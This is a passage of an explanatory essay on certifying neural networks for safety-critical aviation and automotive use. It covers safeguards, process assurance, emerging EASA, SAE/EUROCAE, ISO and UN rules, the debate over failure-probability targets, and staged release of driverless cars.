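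One option is to let the network advise a person. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose the task because bad advice would do little harm. The FAA agreed with the company on what evidence would show that the network met the existing rules.

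But advice can be dangerous if people rely on it. Suppose a network gives hazardous advice once in 10,000 hours and the target is 10^-7 per hour. Pilots must then reject at least 999 of every 1,000 hazardous recommendations. A developer could test this in a flight simulator with 3,000 staged errors, but pilots who expect errors in a test may be more alert than those who have seen good advice for years. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that operators may trust such a system too much and that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

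Another way is to add a conventional safeguard that meets the whole safety requirement. In a warehouse, a neural network might steer a robot while a laser scanner stops it whenever anything comes too close. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs about 1.6 metres to stop. The scanner doesn't have to distinguish a person from a box. If it works, the network's mistakes may delay the robot but won't injure anyone.

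This approach is much harder to use on a motorway. A car at 30 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 73 metres to stop. A safeguard that braked for anything within that distance would brake for ordinary traffic all the time. To avoid this, it has to work out which objects will be in the car's path. That requires recognizing objects, which is the task the designers gave the network because conventional software could not do it well. Driving more slowly or in a separate lane makes a simple safeguard possible again, but makes the vehicle less useful.

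Where a simple safeguard is possible, engineers can check it with the methods that work for conventional software, including formal proof. Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which the organizers planted 48 errors in six car functions. Human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48. One of the tools, which uses formal methods, also found an unplanted 49th error and was 60% to 80% faster. Tudor's company makes that tool, and 48 planted errors are too few to show how many rare errors it would miss.

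The safeguard also has to keep working in the situations that make the network fail. Relaxing the target is easier, but it doesn't reduce the risk to people. If 10^-9 came from an honest estimate of acceptable harm, a target of 10^-6 for the same function allows a thousand times as much harm.

### A disciplined process in place of a number

Aviation regulators have long approved critical software without asking for a measured failure rate. The industry's standard, DO-178C, sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause and lists the objectives developers must meet at each level. Level A, the strictest, has 71 objectives, and level D has 26. The objectives include tracing the code to written requirements and checking how much of it the tests have exercised. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure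 rate".

Several of these objectives make little sense for a neural network. At the stricter levels, testers must show that they have exercised every branch of the program, which helps them find untested code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. An engineer also can't trace one of the network's adjustable numbers to a particular requirement.

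EASA has therefore proposed "learning assurance", which concentrates on the data, the training and the trained network's performance. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, developers must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs as specified on new data. The second requirement brings back the sampling problem, because if the specified performance is one error in a million images, developers still need about three million suitable test images.

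The best argument for relying on process is the record of airline software, which Daniels and Tudor cite. But that software went through a process designed for conventional programs, and neural networks have no comparable record in critical functions. The National Research Council found that good process is too weakly linked to good software to count as evidence of dependability, since even an organization with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

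Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, was harsher, writing that nobody had ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development process and the quality of the product. The best results he knew of came from the British company Praxis, which measured 0.04 defects per thousand lines on a 100,000-line smart card project, or about four defects in total. That count does not show whether the defects would cause a failure every day or once in a million years.

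According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA said at a meeting that it would not accept a disciplined process as the only protection against an error that disables all flight controls. EASA set out this position in a draft that it never formally issued.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

EASA's 2024 guidance excludes networks from the most critical functions for now. It says that the agency will initially accept only applications in which the learned component contains nothing at level A or B. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, draws the same line for aircraft in its draft, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The table compares these limits with the FAA's numerical targets for large airliners:

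| Worst effect of a failure | Average probability per flight hour | Usual software level | Learned components accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 or less | A | No |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 or less | B | No |
| Major | 10^-5 or less | C | Yes |
| Minor | May be above 10^-5 | D | Yes |

The two excluded rows cover the whole range from 10^-7 to 10^-9. In conventional systems, designers can sometimes assign a part a lower level because another part backs it up. EASA does not allow this for parts inside a learned component until it has more experience with them.

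The draft standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December 2026. For air traffic control software, the draft presented in 2025 would allow learned components one level higher than EASA's guidance does.

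EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it published a proposed new edition of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that act without a person present. Comments on that edition closed on 12 August. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

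For cars, the main document on learned components is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. Developers who follow it must set safety requirements for the learned component, manage the training and test data, and monitor the component in use. They must also present an assurance argument, in which they explain why the evidence is sufficient.

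Outside the car industry, ISO and IEC published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. They are not enough for the second, but developers can identify the properties the technology needs and ways to achieve them. No one yet knows how to do that for the third. A technical report contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC began work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that would contain them.

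On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle forum approved a Global Technical Regulation and a corresponding UN Regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the other main duties: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after release.

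The UN rules do not make approval depend on a single performance threshold, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft deliberately avoided. An authority can therefore consider proofs, tests, safeguards and service records together, but two authorities can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

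### The dispute over failure probabilities

Experts have argued for decades about whether approving a system without quantifying its failure rate is a sensible response to the limits of testing or a way to avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective described two groups that drew different lessons from those limits.

Some practitioners, whom Littlewood and Strigini say they respect, reject failure probabilities for design faults. These practitioners think that demanding such numbers wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. They are also dissatisfied with current practice and want better development methods, but they don't want to quantify the results.

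Others defend the aviation approach by arguing that, since nobody can demonstrate 10^-9, DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, was right to allow approval of software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier paraphrased the standard's position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, accepting an insufficient method instead. They admit that some people called this a caricature.

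Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. Experts who dispute which development method is safer are disagreeing about which leads to fewer accidents, and that is a question about frequencies. No one can be certain that a system meets its target, so an honest assessor has to state how much doubt remains. Littlewood and Strigini consider it a benefit of using probabilities that the calculation can show how little reason there is for confidence in 10^-9.

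They also object to how standards connect good practice with numbers. Avoiding and removing faults can make a program more likely to have none, but it does not show that a program with faults fails less than once in 10^8 hours rather than once in 10^6. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what failure rate, if any, they could claim after following the practices for a given integrity level.

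The first group is right that a precise number can mislead, as when developers apply the rule of three to a log from different operating conditions. But leaving the number out does not remove the uncertainty. The second group's argument has a gap, because one kind of evidence does not become sufficient just because another kind is impossible to get.

Many people cite Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can claim, often 10^-4 or 10^-5 failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini deny saying this. They wanted to show how much evidence each claim needs, so that readers could judge whether collecting it was practical. Ladkin comes close to the fixed-limit reading in a 2005 article, where he writes of a "hard mathematical limit" and says that the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours.

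That figure may have been realistic for a few expensive test systems, but 10,000 cars need only 30 hours to collect enough failure-free hours for a 95% bound of 10^-5. Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and what they already know about similar systems. A reactor protection system may need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves many interacting programs. They call it absurd to apply the same limit to both. Designers can also change the limit by planning for testing and proof from the start.

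### Making a weaker claim and releasing in stages

Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices when the evidence falls short. Society can do without the system, use it with limited confidence that it meets its target, or set a less strict target, at least for the system's early years. In the last case, they say, the decision about what risk is acceptable should be openly political, and nobody should overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

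The National Research Council likewise asks developers to state exactly what they claim, under which conditions and how strongly. After 300,000 failure-free hours, a developer might claim 95% confidence that a delivery vehicle has fewer than 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour on dry city streets in daylight. This bound is a hundred times weaker than 10^-7 per hour, but the evidence supports it and its limits are explicit.

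The developer can then release a small fleet and enlarge it as the record grows. Suppose the fleet doubles its total hours at each stage, and its operators stop it after the first dangerous failure. The first doubling adds 300,000 hours. If the true rate is 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, there is a 95% chance of at least one during that stage. A large fleet of the same vehicles would have about 300 dangerous failures if nobody intervened until it had driven 30 million hours.

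Staging limits the harm, but it does not make a perfect record likely. To support a claim of 10^-7, the developer needs about 30 million failure-free hours, 100 times the original record. For an assessor who began with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of getting that far without a failure is

300,000 / 30,000,000 = 1%.

The same formula gives a system that has run without failure an even chance of running as long again without one. The number of stages does not change the result. An assessor with good reasons for confidence in the design would expect better odds, but a plan for staged release should cover what happens after a failure, because one is quite likely.

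Staged release also works only if operators notice failures and can withdraw the vehicles quickly. It offers little protection against a fault that affects the whole fleet on the same day. The record of past driving becomes weaker evidence about future failures when the vehicles meet new roads or new weather, or when the system is retrained.

### The cost of waiting and the early risk

The strongest case for accepting a weaker claim is that delay can also kill people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late releases of driverless cars in the United States. Two of its scenarios are:

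| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars keep improving and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in all of them.

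The model assumes that the cars' safety is known, but testing has trouble establishing this. By the formula in RAND's own 2016 study, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing that cars have a death rate 10% below the human one. Kalra acknowledges the problem and asks how anyone would know that cars had reached a given level of safety before they were in wide use.

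Misjudging how safe self-driving cars are at release can do serious harm. Human drivers cause about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles on average. Over that distance, cars that are 10% safer would prevent about 0.1 deaths, while cars that are ten times as dangerous would cause about ten more. Counting only these miles, release can be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents if the chance of the dangerous case is more than about 1%. Supporters of early release can argue that the experience saves far more lives later, but developers can gain much of that experience with a small fleet, which would do less harm if the cars turned out to be dangerous.

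The early risk and the later benefit also fall on different people. Passengers can choose whether to ride in a driverless car, but pedestrians and cyclists cannot choose whether to share the road with it. Some of them might die so that other people are safer 20 years later. Supporters can reply that human drivers also put pedestrians at risk, and that states license teenagers who drive worse than average. This reply is convincing if the new cars are at least as safe as the traffic they replace. If nobody knows whether they are, the people on the street are in an experiment they did not agree to.

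Kalra herself says the right time to release driverless cars is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". She does not recommend releasing them as soon as they are slightly better than average, because a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. RAND discloses that her husband was a co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and says he had no influence on the research.

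The argument from delay also depends on how dangerous the existing system is. Human driving kills so many people that even a modest improvement would save many lives. Airliners already have far fewer fatal accidents per hour, and conventional software handles their critical functions. Replacing that software with a network shown to fail less than once in 10^5 hours would save no identifiable lives, and it could add a risk up to 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.
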